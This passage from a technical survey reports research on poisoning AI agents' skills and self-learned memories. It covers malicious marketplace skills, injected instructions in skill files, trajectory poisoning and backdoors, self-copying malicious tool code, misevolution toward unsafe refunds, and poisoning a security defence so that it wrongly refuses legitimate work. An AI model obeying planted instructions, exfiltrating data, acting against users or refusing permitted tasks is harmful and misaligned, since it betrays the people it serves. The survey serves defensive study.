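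The evidence is better for skills that steer an agent's advice for profit. One of the five skills Unit 42 reported, money-radar, was presented as a way to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list, which earned the author a commission. The author could change what every installed copy recommended at any time by editing the list, without publishing a new version of the skill.

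This case meets the test for de facto control. The author chose the recommendations, and users who installed a comparison tool had not approved advice designed to earn the author commissions. The change lasted as long as the skill remained installed. It covered only financial questions but affected everyone who used the skill. Daily scans of the skill's files would miss changes to the list of recommendations, because the list was on another server. The researcher who steered the agent Ash through an editable document had the same advantage.

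The other skill, letssendit, contained instructions for agents to pay cryptocurrency into a wallet belonging to the skill's operator. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and sell once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The agents were spending their owners' money on the operator's plan, though Unit 42 does not report how much anyone lost.

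### How often agents obey

Schmotz and colleagues tested how readily agents follow harmful instructions in an otherwise useful skill. Their benchmark, Skill-Inject, contains 23 skills and 202 pairs, each matching an injected instruction with an ordinary task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is obviously harmful, such as one to delete all the user's files. In the other 126, it could be legitimate in some settings, such as one to back up presentations. The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent.

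For obviously harmful instructions, they measured success in a single run and also tried each instruction at five places in the skill file:

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in at least one of five places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
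| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns come from different sets of instructions and different automated judges, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, the Opus figures suggest that repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 15.9% chance per attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed in about 58% of cases, but the observed rate is 19.4%. Opus seems to refuse most of these instructions wherever they appear. Sonnet is less consistent, so moving an instruction helps the attacker more.

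The ambiguous instructions worked more often. Without any relevant policy, agents carried out between 41.0% of them (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). This isn't always a failure, because some companies do want such backups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rule in the system prompt that either prohibited or permitted the action. They also tested what happened when the attacker could add a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent sees before it receives a task. The following rates are averages over three models:

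| Rule in the system prompt | Instruction in the skill's main text | Sentence in the description as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Prohibits the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Permits the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

An ideal agent would score 0% in the second row and 100% in the third. The prohibition helped, but these agents still broke it about a quarter of the time, and the added sentence removed most of the benefit. Permission didn't make them more willing to act, so they weren't simply applying the rule they were given. Claude models in particular tended to distrust the permission.

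Agents carried out 71.8% of ambiguous instructions when the harmful part was in a script, compared with 53.8% when it was in the skill's text. Agents often carried out the scripted instructions because they ran the script without reading it.

Skill-Inject measures what an agent does during one task, not whether the agent has changed afterwards. Data theft is its largest attack category, though it also includes biased output and poisoned training data. But an instruction in an installed skill can have a lasting effect without entering memory, because the agent reads it every time it loads that skill. The benchmark tested models from early 2026, and the ranking may not hold for their successors.

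### How an author gets a skill chosen

When several skills could do a job, the agent's choice starts from descriptions that the skills' authors wrote. Saha and colleagues tested whether an author could exploit this. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts, and made four copies of each. Every copy worked exactly like the original but had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to use it, claimed its author actively maintained it, or claimed it was secure and trustworthy.

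The agent then received a suitable task and a choice between the original and one copy. With five tasks per skill, this made

100 skills × 4 copies × 5 tasks = 2,000 trials

for each of four models, including GPT-5. On average, the agents chose the copy with the added sentence in 77.6% of trials, although the two skills worked equally well. All four sentences had an effect, and exaggerated abilities and direct commands had the strongest.

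An agent can reasonably prefer a skill that someone maintains, but here it accepted the skill author's claim without checking it. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the claim itself. Agents may prefer longer descriptions, and no copy had a neutral extra sentence to test for this. Real users also rarely have two skills that differ by only one sentence, and an honest competitor with a better description might win back much of the advantage.

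Before an agent can choose a skill from the marketplace, the skill has to appear in its search results. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking with the score

S = S_lex + S_vec + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

where S_lex measures shared words and S_vec measures similarity of meaning. An author can raise S_vec by adding text that brings the skill closer to a common search. On one OpenAI search model, such additions raised it by 16.4% on average. If S_vec was 0.4 before, it would gain about 0.066, which is enough to offset a rival's having 2.3 times as many downloads, assuming natural logarithms.

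The added text put 80% of the altered skills in the top ten, but each competed with only about 20 others, so about half would have ranked that high by chance. The 56% that reached the top three are better evidence that the text worked, since chance would give about 15%. Downloads gave the original skills some protection. In a test with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, altered copies with no downloads outranked the originals in 94% of cases at launch but in only 40% an hour later, probably because the originals had gained downloads.

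Together, these methods could let a skill's author draw requests away from competitors, even if the skill contains nothing a malware scanner would recognise. Whoever published a skill like money-radar could use them to reach more people. Saha and colleagues recommend that agents choose skills based on evidence rather than skill authors' claims, and that marketplaces explain why a skill ranked highly or passed review.

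## Skills an agent writes from planted experience

On ClawHub, users installed skills that strangers had written. When an agent extracts skills from its own past tasks, nobody has to install anything, but outsiders can still plant material in its records that the agent turns into lasting instructions. This is called trajectory poisoning, and researchers demonstrated several such attacks in the laboratory between May and October 2026.

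### From a finished task to a stored skill

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divides skill extraction into four stages. The last two are "persist" and "route".

1. **Load.** The software collects trajectories of finished tasks.
2. **Transform.** A language model looks for reusable procedures and writes each one up as a skill, with a name, a description and instructions or code.
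3. **Store.** The software saves the skill in a library, separately from the trajectories.
4. **Select.** When a new task arrives, the software picks the skills that seem to fit it.

Suppose the kitchen appliance shop's agent handles two complaints. The first is about a blender that arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the manufacturer's warranty page and issues a refund. It handles the second complaint, about a toaster, the same way, except that it consults a page whose author has planted an extra step, so it also sends the order details to an address outside the shop.

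Both customers get their money, so both trajectories look like successes and the software loads them. The model then drops names, dates and dead ends, and keeps the steps that seem to have helped. The blender case becomes a skill with three steps: find the order, check the warranty, and refund the customer. The toaster case becomes a similar skill with a fourth step that sends the order details away. The library doesn't show that this step came from a stranger's web page. If someone reports a broken kettle a month later and the software selects the four-step skill, the agent may send this customer's details away too, without visiting the page again.

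If the shop later discovers the page and deletes the toaster trajectory, that removes an entry from the agent's memory, M, but leaves the skill in the skill library, K.

### SkillJack: 150 trajectories and two systems

Ying and colleagues built 150 trajectories for simulated everyday apps. In 65 of them, a harmful action appeared to be part of ordinary work. Another 65 were openly malicious versions, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions sent data out, gained extra permissions, made unauthorised transfers or left a way back into the system.

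They gave these trajectories to two systems. SkillX extracts several small skills from each trajectory, while Anything2Skill turns documents and other records into fewer, longer skills. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, extracted the skills and judged whether trajectories and skills were malicious. The following results are for the 65 disguised trajectories.

| System | Trajectories that produced a skill | Trajectories the judge flagged | Extracted skills the judge flagged |
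|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | About 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, whole document | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, user turns only | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates how much harder the harm became to detect, because the first figure is a percentage of trajectories and the second is a percentage of skills. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 trajectories, or about four from each. If only one of those four contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would flag only about 25% of the skills.

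In another test, the skills' names and documentation, which the extraction step had written, also misled the judge. In samples of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content, but 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. A developer therefore can't assume that a check that works on trajectories will work on the skills made from them.

#### Selection for later tasks

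For SkillX, Ying and colleagues ran 32 tasks of the kind the attack targeted, and 56.2% triggered a planted skill. For Anything2Skill, 89.2% of 65 such tasks did.

These are proxy measures from one model, taken when the agent selected a skill, and they are not rates of live compromise. A task counted as triggered if the selected skill matched a list of risky patterns or the judge called it malicious, even if the agent did not carry out the action. In a small additional check, the model wrote code with dangerous calls in three of four planted tasks, but nobody ran that code against a live service.

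This way of counting also means the two main findings can't be combined. A skill that both detectors missed would not have counted as triggered, so the 56.2% doesn't mean that the agent selected an undetected harmful skill in more than half the tasks.

The libraries were also unusually favourable to the attacker. About 86% of the skills in the SkillX library came from planted trajectories, as did all 30 in the Anything2Skill library. In a shop with hundreds of legitimate skills, the planted ones would have far more competition. The search program also retrieved harmful skills for unrelated clean tasks, in 20% of cases with SkillX and 95% with Anything2Skill.

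#### After the source records are gone

Ying and colleagues then ran 25 tasks in three ways. With a planted trajectory directly in the context window, 68% of the tasks triggered the harmful behaviour. With only the extracted skills, 40% did, and after the researchers had deleted the source trajectories, 32% still did. The study's persistence rate of 80% is the ratio of the last two figures:

0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80

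Ten tasks triggered before the deletion and eight afterwards. Deleting a trajectory doesn't change the skill library, so all ten should still have triggered. The difference may only reflect variation in what the model selected or how it judged the skill, in which case the deletion had no protective effect.

The raw trajectory was the stronger attack while it remained in memory, but deleting it did not remove the skill the agent had written from it. To remove the attack, an operator would need to know which skills came from which trajectories. In *MemoryDojo*, deleting the original note might not have been enough either, because of later copies.

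#### Accepting evidence only from the user

In one mode, Anything2Skill treats only the user's turns in a conversation as evidence for a skill and rejects one-off tasks that express no lasting wish. This mode produced skills from 7 of the 65 disguised trajectories (10.8%), compared with 41.5% when the system read the whole record as a document.

The difference matters because it comes from a rule about who may supply evidence, which doesn't require recognising malicious text. In the toaster case, the customer never asked the agent to send the order details anywhere. If only the customer's words count as evidence, the author of the web page has no direct way to add that step to a skill.

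However, the rule excludes much of what skill extraction is meant to capture. The agent worked out how to check a warranty through its own actions, which this mode would ignore. The rule also offers little protection against a hostile user, who writes the turns that count as evidence. The 10.8% figure depends on the researchers having put the harmful action in the agent's turns. To judge the trade-off, an operator would also need to know how many useful skills the mode extracts from honest work.

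Ying and colleagues tested two other defences on 15 SkillX tasks. The attack still triggered on one task when a model reviewed skills before storage, and on none when a monitor blocked risky actions as the agent worked. With both defences, it triggered on two, apparently because the review had removed some skills and the software then selected others whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. The sample is too small to show that combining the defences is worse, but the result is a reason to test them together.

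### What turns a record into a lesson

A planted trajectory has no lasting effect if the extraction step ignores it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, list three conditions for success:

- **Inclusion.** The record passes any filters and reaches the model that writes the skills.
- **Attribution.** The model credits the planted step with the task's success, or blames its absence for a failure.
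- **Realisation.** The step survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

In the toaster case, the most likely obstacle is attribution. A careful model might notice that sending the order details away did not help get the refund, and leave that step out of the skill.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack mainly on SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users and shares the resulting skills among them. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who can see the current skill but not other people's sessions. Three of the 30 trajectories in each batch were planted. The planted behaviours leaked data, deleted source files, changed where software packages came from or switched off safety checks.

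The behaviour appeared in the new skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91.0%. The rate varied with the model that wrote the skills, from 70% for GPT-5.4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the Qwen models. Repetition made a large difference:

| Planted trajectories | Batch size | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
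| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |

Software that extracts skills is supposed to ignore accidents and keep what recurs. That protects it from a single odd record, but two matching records are enough to make a planted step look like a pattern. Adding unrelated, legitimate material gave little protection, as in Hillel and colleagues' rating attack.

The attack succeeded less often on Trace2Skill, which analyses each trajectory separately before merging the lessons. The behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Success fell most for switching off safety checks, from 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw to 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill. Trace2Skill was learning from failed tasks in this experiment, and removing a safety check rarely looks like the missing step in a spreadsheet task.

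Chen and colleagues measured only what the finished skill contained and never had an agent carry it out. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional checks on the quality of sessions and new skills. Those checks don't cover who supplied the evidence, so it's unclear how much they would have helped.

#### An attacker who only asks questions

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) gives the attacker less access. In its Trajectory Backdoor Attack (TBA), the attacker can only submit requests and read the answers, as in MINJA. These requests lead the agent to perform an extra action whenever a certain cue is present and to state this rule in its reasoning. The rule then appears in trajectories from different tasks, so the extraction step treats it as a general lesson.

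The experiments used two extraction systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, and three sets of tasks. Each run extracted a skill from 40 trajectories, then tested it on new tasks that didn't mention the rule. The extra action was a harmless stand-in, such as adding an identifier to an answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both performed this action and solved the task.

| How the skill came about | Success on SkillOpt | Success on Trace2Skill |
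|---|---|---|
| Clean trajectories only | 0% | 0% |
| TBA, default Qwen model | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| TBA, GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Writing the rule directly into a skill succeeded 51.7% of the time with the default model, only slightly more often than TBA. The main limit on success was the agent's ability to do the tasks. On SkillOpt, the agent solved 50.0% of the tasks with the cue and took the attacker's action while solving 45.6%, so about 91% of its correct solutions included that action.

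The backdoor had a success rate of 39.4% when only 5 of the 40 trajectories contained the cue. The rate rose to 51.7% with 20 but was 37.8% with all 40, probably because the extraction step then had no examples of when to leave the action out. The backdoor also persisted through five further updates from clean trajectories, with a success rate between 42.2% and 46.7%. Nothing in those updates contradicted the rule, so the software did not remove it.

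#### A retest with much lower rates

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the attacks of Ying and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues on two systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill, trying each attack nine times on each system. Only three of the 36 attempts put the complete harmful behaviour into a skill, and all three used the SkillJack attack on Trace2Skill. The systems rejected 24 attempts as unsafe and kept only part of the behaviour in the other nine.

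This contrasts sharply with the 61.5% that Chen and colleagues report, also for Trace2Skill. But in *SkillPoison*'s main comparison, both older attacks succeed more than 80% of the time on one benchmark with Trace2Skill. Evidently, whether a planted record works depends heavily on the task, the model and the definition of success, so no single percentage describes the risk.

### Correct work that teaches a wrong lesson

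Zhang and colleagues propose an attack that uses no harmful actions, only tasks the agent really solved with a method that was right for them. The attack gets the extraction step to turn that method into a general rule. For example, a shop may sensibly let customers keep a cheap kettle that arrived cracked, because return postage costs more than the kettle is worth. If the selected records contain only such cases, the extracted skill may say that customers never have to send back damaged goods. An agent following that skill could then let a customer keep an expensive oven that the shop should have asked to have returned.

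With 15 successful experiences, the attack succeeded in 17.86% to 95.71% of cases across two systems and three benchmarks. The lowest rate was with AutoSkill and the highest with Trace2Skill, both on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. With Trace2Skill, the agent's accuracy on that test fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. Guessing would give about 50% on a yes-or-no test, so the agent was consistently applying a rule that gave the wrong answer.

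This attacker has more power than an ordinary user, because he can choose which experiences the system learns from and attach notes on why a method worked. The notes seem to be essential to the attack in at least one setting. On a test of logical inference with AutoSkill, accuracy was 94% without an attack, 24% with the whole attack, and 96% with the correct experiences but no notes. An operator who lets outsiders contribute work but not explanations might therefore stop much of this attack, though leaving out the notes made almost no difference on a programming test.

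*OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning; Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) achieved something similar with ordinary user access. The attacker submits unusual cases with solutions that are correct for those cases but fail elsewhere, and warns of severe consequences if the solutions aren't used. When the agent later reflects on its experience, it writes an overly broad rule and gives it high priority. The rule then enters a memory that influences later sessions.

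| Agent and subject | Accuracy after normal learning | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 91.43% | 40.29% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 87.14% | 42.86% |
| GPT-4o, tool use | 98.25% | 86.84% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, mathematics | 98.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, medicine | 93.14% | 69.43% |

With GPT-4o, the attack also raised the average number of steps per tool task from 1.18 to 2.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable, but the table supports this only for mathematics. In medicine, GPT-5.4 lost about 24 percentage points and GPT-4o lost about 44. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to skill extraction, it succeeded in at most 20.52% of cases, so an attack on an agent's reflections may not carry over to its skills.

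Checking facts helps little against either attack, because the solutions are correct. A reviewer has to check whether the rule holds outside the cases it came from. One way to test this is to try each new skill on tasks unlike its source, such as a complaint about an oven when the skill came from complaints about kettles.

### Copies that outlive the original

Chen and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop but did not measure it. Once a poisoned skill guides the agent, the agent's new trajectories repeat the planted behaviour, and the next extraction may treat them as independent evidence for that behaviour. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, measured a related loop in coding agents that write new tools by imitating old ones.

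The attacker publishes skills in a shared library like ClawHub, and the attack works even if the agent never runs them. While writing its own tool, the agent reads a planted skill as an example, copies the skill's hidden code into the new tool, and stores that tool under a new name. In later tasks, the agent can retrieve this copy and use it as an example for new tools.

The researchers added eight planted skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 programming tasks. They calculated the rate at which agents poisoned their own libraries as

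share of tasks where the agent saw a planted skill × share of those in which it copied the code

The software retrieved a planted skill for 78.4% of tasks with every model. The share of those cases in which the model copied the code ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 20.3% to 41.8% of all tasks. The eight planted skills became 39 to 72 malicious skills.

Wu and colleagues ran the copied code in a sealed test environment, and nearly all of it contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a selected skill. But the setup encouraged copying, since the agent wrote a new tool for each task and could use retrieved skills only as reference text. An agent that mostly runs existing tools would make fewer copies. The planted skills also had features designed to encourage imitation. Without those features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro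 still copied the code in 11.1% of tasks.

#### Removing the eight planted skills

To test whether self-poisoning would continue without the planted skills, the researchers removed them after the initial round. In each of five further rounds, they replaced half of the library with tools the agent had just written. The self-poisoning rate rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly twice its rate in the single-round test. It rose slightly with Gemma 4, to 29.4%, and held steady with Devstral. It fell immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, and slowly with GPT-OSS.

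The study explains these differences with a formula of the kind epidemiologists use. The average number of new infected skills that each existing one produces per round is

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies the code from an infected skill it retrieves, q is the number of times it retrieves that skill per round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. The infection can grow if ρ is above 1 and dies out if ρ is below 1. With invented values of c = 0.5, q = 4 and φ = 0.5, ρ is exactly 1. If the skill is so specialised that the agent retrieves it only once per round, ρ drops to 0.25.

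This is roughly what happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It copied the code more readily than Gemma 4, but its tools were so specific that later tasks didn't retrieve the infected ones. Qwen and Gemma wrote general tools that later tasks kept retrieving. The formula isn't fully reliable, however, because a rough estimate from it had predicted that the infection would persist with DeepSeek too.

A fixed instruction in the system prompt not to copy such code reduced the rate to at most 1.8% in the main tests, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But the instruction only targets copying, and it may not stop an extraction step from drawing a bad lesson from a trajectory.

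### How much harmful drift arises anyway

An agent can learn harmful habits without an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary programming tasks and summarising the strategies that had worked. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

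In another experiment, agents wrote tools and reused them. An agent might, for example, write a tool for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive that could overwrite files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. These failures count as drift only in a loose sense, because some of the tools were insecure from the start and reuse just spread the flaw.

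Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. The models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote these records themselves, the figure measures how strongly agents follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

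In a longer simulation, which comes closer to a natural baseline, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its behaviour on test questions suddenly became much less safe. In the tests with prepared histories, telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped only partly, reducing unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

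#### Telling drift from an attack

In the laboratory, researchers can test whether planted records caused a behaviour by repeating the same learning process without them. When Luo and colleagues did this, their backdoor appeared in 0% of clean runs. A very specific behaviour, such as sending order details to one outside address, is also unlikely to arise by chance, and the address may reveal who planted it.

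Over-general rules are much harder to attribute. In the sentence-comparison test with Trace2Skill, Zhang and colleagues found that agents applied the target rule in 98.57% of cases without the attack and 99.52% with it. Someone who checked only whether the agent used the rule would have seen almost no difference, even though accuracy had collapsed.

The refund in the simulation by Shao and colleagues is even harder. A customer who wanted to teach the agent to give refunds could have made the same request and left the same rating as one who only wanted the money. The trajectories and the resulting lesson would be identical, because a trajectory doesn't record the customer's intention.

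An operator can still look for signs of an attack. If most of the records behind a rule come from one account or website, that source is suspect. The operator can also repeat the extraction without those records and see whether the rule disappears. If it does, the rule depended on that source, though the influence may have been accidental. Both checks work only if the system has kept a link from each skill to the trajectories behind it. The shop has to correct a bad refund rule wherever it came from, but it needs to know the origin to decide whether to block a customer or change how its agent learns.

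## A security defence that learns the wrong rule

An attacker may want to make an agent refuse legitimate work, rather than use poisoned skills to make it do things it shouldn't. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) caused such refusals in an agent protected by a defence that writes its own security rules from the attacks it encounters. After one attack, the agent refused many legitimate requests of the same kind, while the defence kept blocking the attack itself.

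*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already shown that attackers can use false alarms in safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. A safeguard that learns after release gives attackers another way to cause false alarms, because they supply the attacks it learns from.

### How the defence learns

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, introduced the defence, called SED for short. It leaves the model's weights alone and keeps everything it learns in memory:

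1. When the agent finishes a task, a language model acting as judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did something harmful. SED stores nothing from harmless or refused tasks.
2. Another call to a model turns a harmful trajectory into up to three rules. Each rule states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond.
3. The software merges each rule with a similar one or files it in a tree, where general rules sit above specific ones.
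4. When a new request arrives, the software adds up to three of the best-matching rules to the system prompt, along with the general rules above them.

One harmful trajectory is enough to produce a rule. The rule has to be broader than the incident, because a rule that named one attacker's email address would not stop an attacker who used a different one. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents that use tools, SED cut the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

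The two papers disagree about how SED chose which trajectories to learn from in that test. Le and colleagues write that SED's judge never saw the benchmark's labels. Noor and Jiang write that the released code used AgentDojo's own checker to make the choice. An operator has no such checker, so Noor and Jiang let the judge choose instead.

### One injection, ten runs

The main experiment takes place in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The agent reads text that contains an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it does so. The judge correctly calls this harmful. The agent should learn not to change a channel's membership when the instruction comes from a message or web page it reads. Instead, SED may write a rule that treats adding people as harmful in itself, and the agent would then refuse when a user asks it to add a new colleague.

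The protected agent ran on Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged trajectories and wrote the rules. Noor and Jiang compared a memory containing one ordinary injection episode with a poisoned memory that also contained the episode with the private channel. They then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, plus four unrelated tasks. They ran each condition ten times.

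| Over ten runs | Clean memory | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one legitimate request refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52% of the membership tasks, compared with 36% in the first. Noor and Jiang consider the batches consistent because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (38–65% and 24–50%). But each group of five tasks shared one memory, and the intervals treat all 50 as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Every poisoned run in both batches fell short of the clean result, which is a more reliable finding. Poisoned episodes after the first did not broaden the rule.

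### Why this is a loss of service

The lasting effect here is a loss of service rather than a breach. The broad rule keeps legitimate users from getting their work done, but it doesn't let the attacker read or change anything new. The original injection had succeeded in all six places where the researchers planted it when there was no defence, but it failed in all 60 trials against the poisoned defence.

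The attack begins with a real breach, in which an outsider enters the private channel. The operator might remove the outsider and consider the incident closed, but the rule SED wrote from the incident would keep blocking colleagues.

Such a loss is easy to miss. If membership requests make up 2% of an agent's work, a fall from 100% to 36% on those requests lowers its overall success by only 1.3 percentage points. A refusal also looks like caution, so users may not report it as a fault. One injected refund might teach the kitchen appliance shop's defence to distrust refunds, which could be enough harm for a competitor's purposes. If customers complained and the operator switched the defence off in response, the original attack would work again.

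The attacker meets all three conditions for de facto control, but his control is crude because he chooses the rule's subject, not its wording. When Noor and Jiang repeated the attack with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, SED sometimes wrote a narrow rule and sometimes a broad one, so the effect was weaker and varied more.

Wang and colleagues also exploited over-general rules, but they had to construct misleading cases for an agent learning to solve tasks. SED learned the wrong rule from a real attack it had correctly recognised.

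### What stops the attack

If the agent ignores the first injection, there is no harmful trajectory, so SED learns nothing. In a test with one injection in Slack and one in a banking setting, Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b obeyed in 28 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted all 16. Noor and Jiang say DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted in both settings, but they give a figure only for banking, where it obeyed in 0 of 16 attempts in a separate test.

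These results don't show that the three models are safe from the attack, because the attacker needs only one success. If the attempts were independent, 0 successes in 16 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Kimi K3 also did worse when Le and colleagues tested it without a defence on simulated customer records, office work and coding. It carried out planted instructions in 26% to 41% of cases.

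Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to corrupt SED directly, and all of them failed:

- SED did not copy the attacker's text into a rule, because it described the attack in its own words.
- Extra memories did not crowd out a useful rule, because the software retrieves rules by relevance and not by age.
- Related rules did not lead the software to merge them into an unsafe one.
- False claims that harm had occurred fooled the judge in none of ten cases.
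- The judge recognised the harm in all three cases where the attack was spread over several innocent-looking steps.

The samples are small, but they suggest that the judge bases its verdict on what the agent did rather than on what a document claims. The weak point was turning a correct verdict into a rule.

Ordinary use also reduced the damage. As harmless tasks accumulated, success on the membership tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%, although requests to add several people at once were still affected. The rule stayed in memory. Noor and Jiang don't explain the recovery, but one possible cause is that SED revises a rule with a low success rate once it has retrieved it at least five times.

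### Wrong lessons without an attacker

SED can learn an excessive rule even if nobody attacks it. In Noor and Jiang's tests, the judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED then learned from these tasks as if they had been attacks. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

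Le and colleagues reported similar evidence in the original study. They let SED learn 14 rules from harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents help with misuse, and then gave the agent harmless tasks. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but included a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The judge classified them as harmful, and the rules SED learned from them then blocked similar tasks.

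The agent refused these tasks although SED's standing instructions tell it to apply a rule only within its stated scope and to help if the underlying task is harmless.

### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to make SED's rules narrower. In the simpler one, the model that writes the rule gets a harmless example alongside the attack. For the private channel, the harmless example could be a user asking the agent to add a colleague. Both cases involve the same action, so the model has to find another difference, such as who asked for it.

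The other repair, the broadness check, tests a rule before SED saves it. A model invents eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, with new names and channels. A rule is too broad if it would reject these requests, or if it restricts actions such as adding people or granting access regardless of who requested them. SED rewrites an overly broad rule at most twice, and tests whether each new version still catches the original attack. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that catches the attack.

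| Memory | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

The injection failed in all 60 trials under every condition, so neither repair weakened protection against it. The figures for gpt-oss-120b cover only the two tasks it could reliably do with a clean memory. Neither repair is clearly better, because their order differs between the models and Nemotron's confidence intervals overlap.

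The broadness check does not require anyone to supply an example by hand, and it covers more variations of a request. With Nemotron, the agent could add several people at once in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 after the single harmless example. But the researchers tested the check only on membership requests, and part of it looks specifically for rules about adding people and granting access. A defence for a shop would need an equivalent test for refunds.

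Of the 25 rules that SED proposed in the runs with the check, 15 were already narrow enough, nine became so after rewriting, and one remained too broad. In some of the remaining refusals, the rule correctly exempted requests from the user, but the agent still refused a legitimate request because it closely resembled the attack. Checking a rule's wording can't prevent these refusals, so the operator would also have to test how the agent behaves with the rule in place.

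### Membrane: learning from pairs

The idea of the matched example comes from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard that decides whether a request may reach the model or agent. Each entry in the guard's memory describes requests to block and similar ones to allow. When the researchers stopped Membrane learning from these pairs, the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests to which they had added harmless counterparts, and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. This is good evidence that a defence needs examples of what to allow.

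Choi and colleagues also poisoned Membrane's memory, in one experiment to cause false refusals and in another to let harmful requests through. They did this after Membrane had learned from 80 clean pairs. The results at a 20% poisoning rate were as follows:

| Attacker's access | False refusals, if that was the aim | Harmful requests let through, if that was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.8% | 2.1% |
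| Can influence only the feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Can write entries directly | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Can write entries directly, but unvetted entries get a tenth of the usual weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

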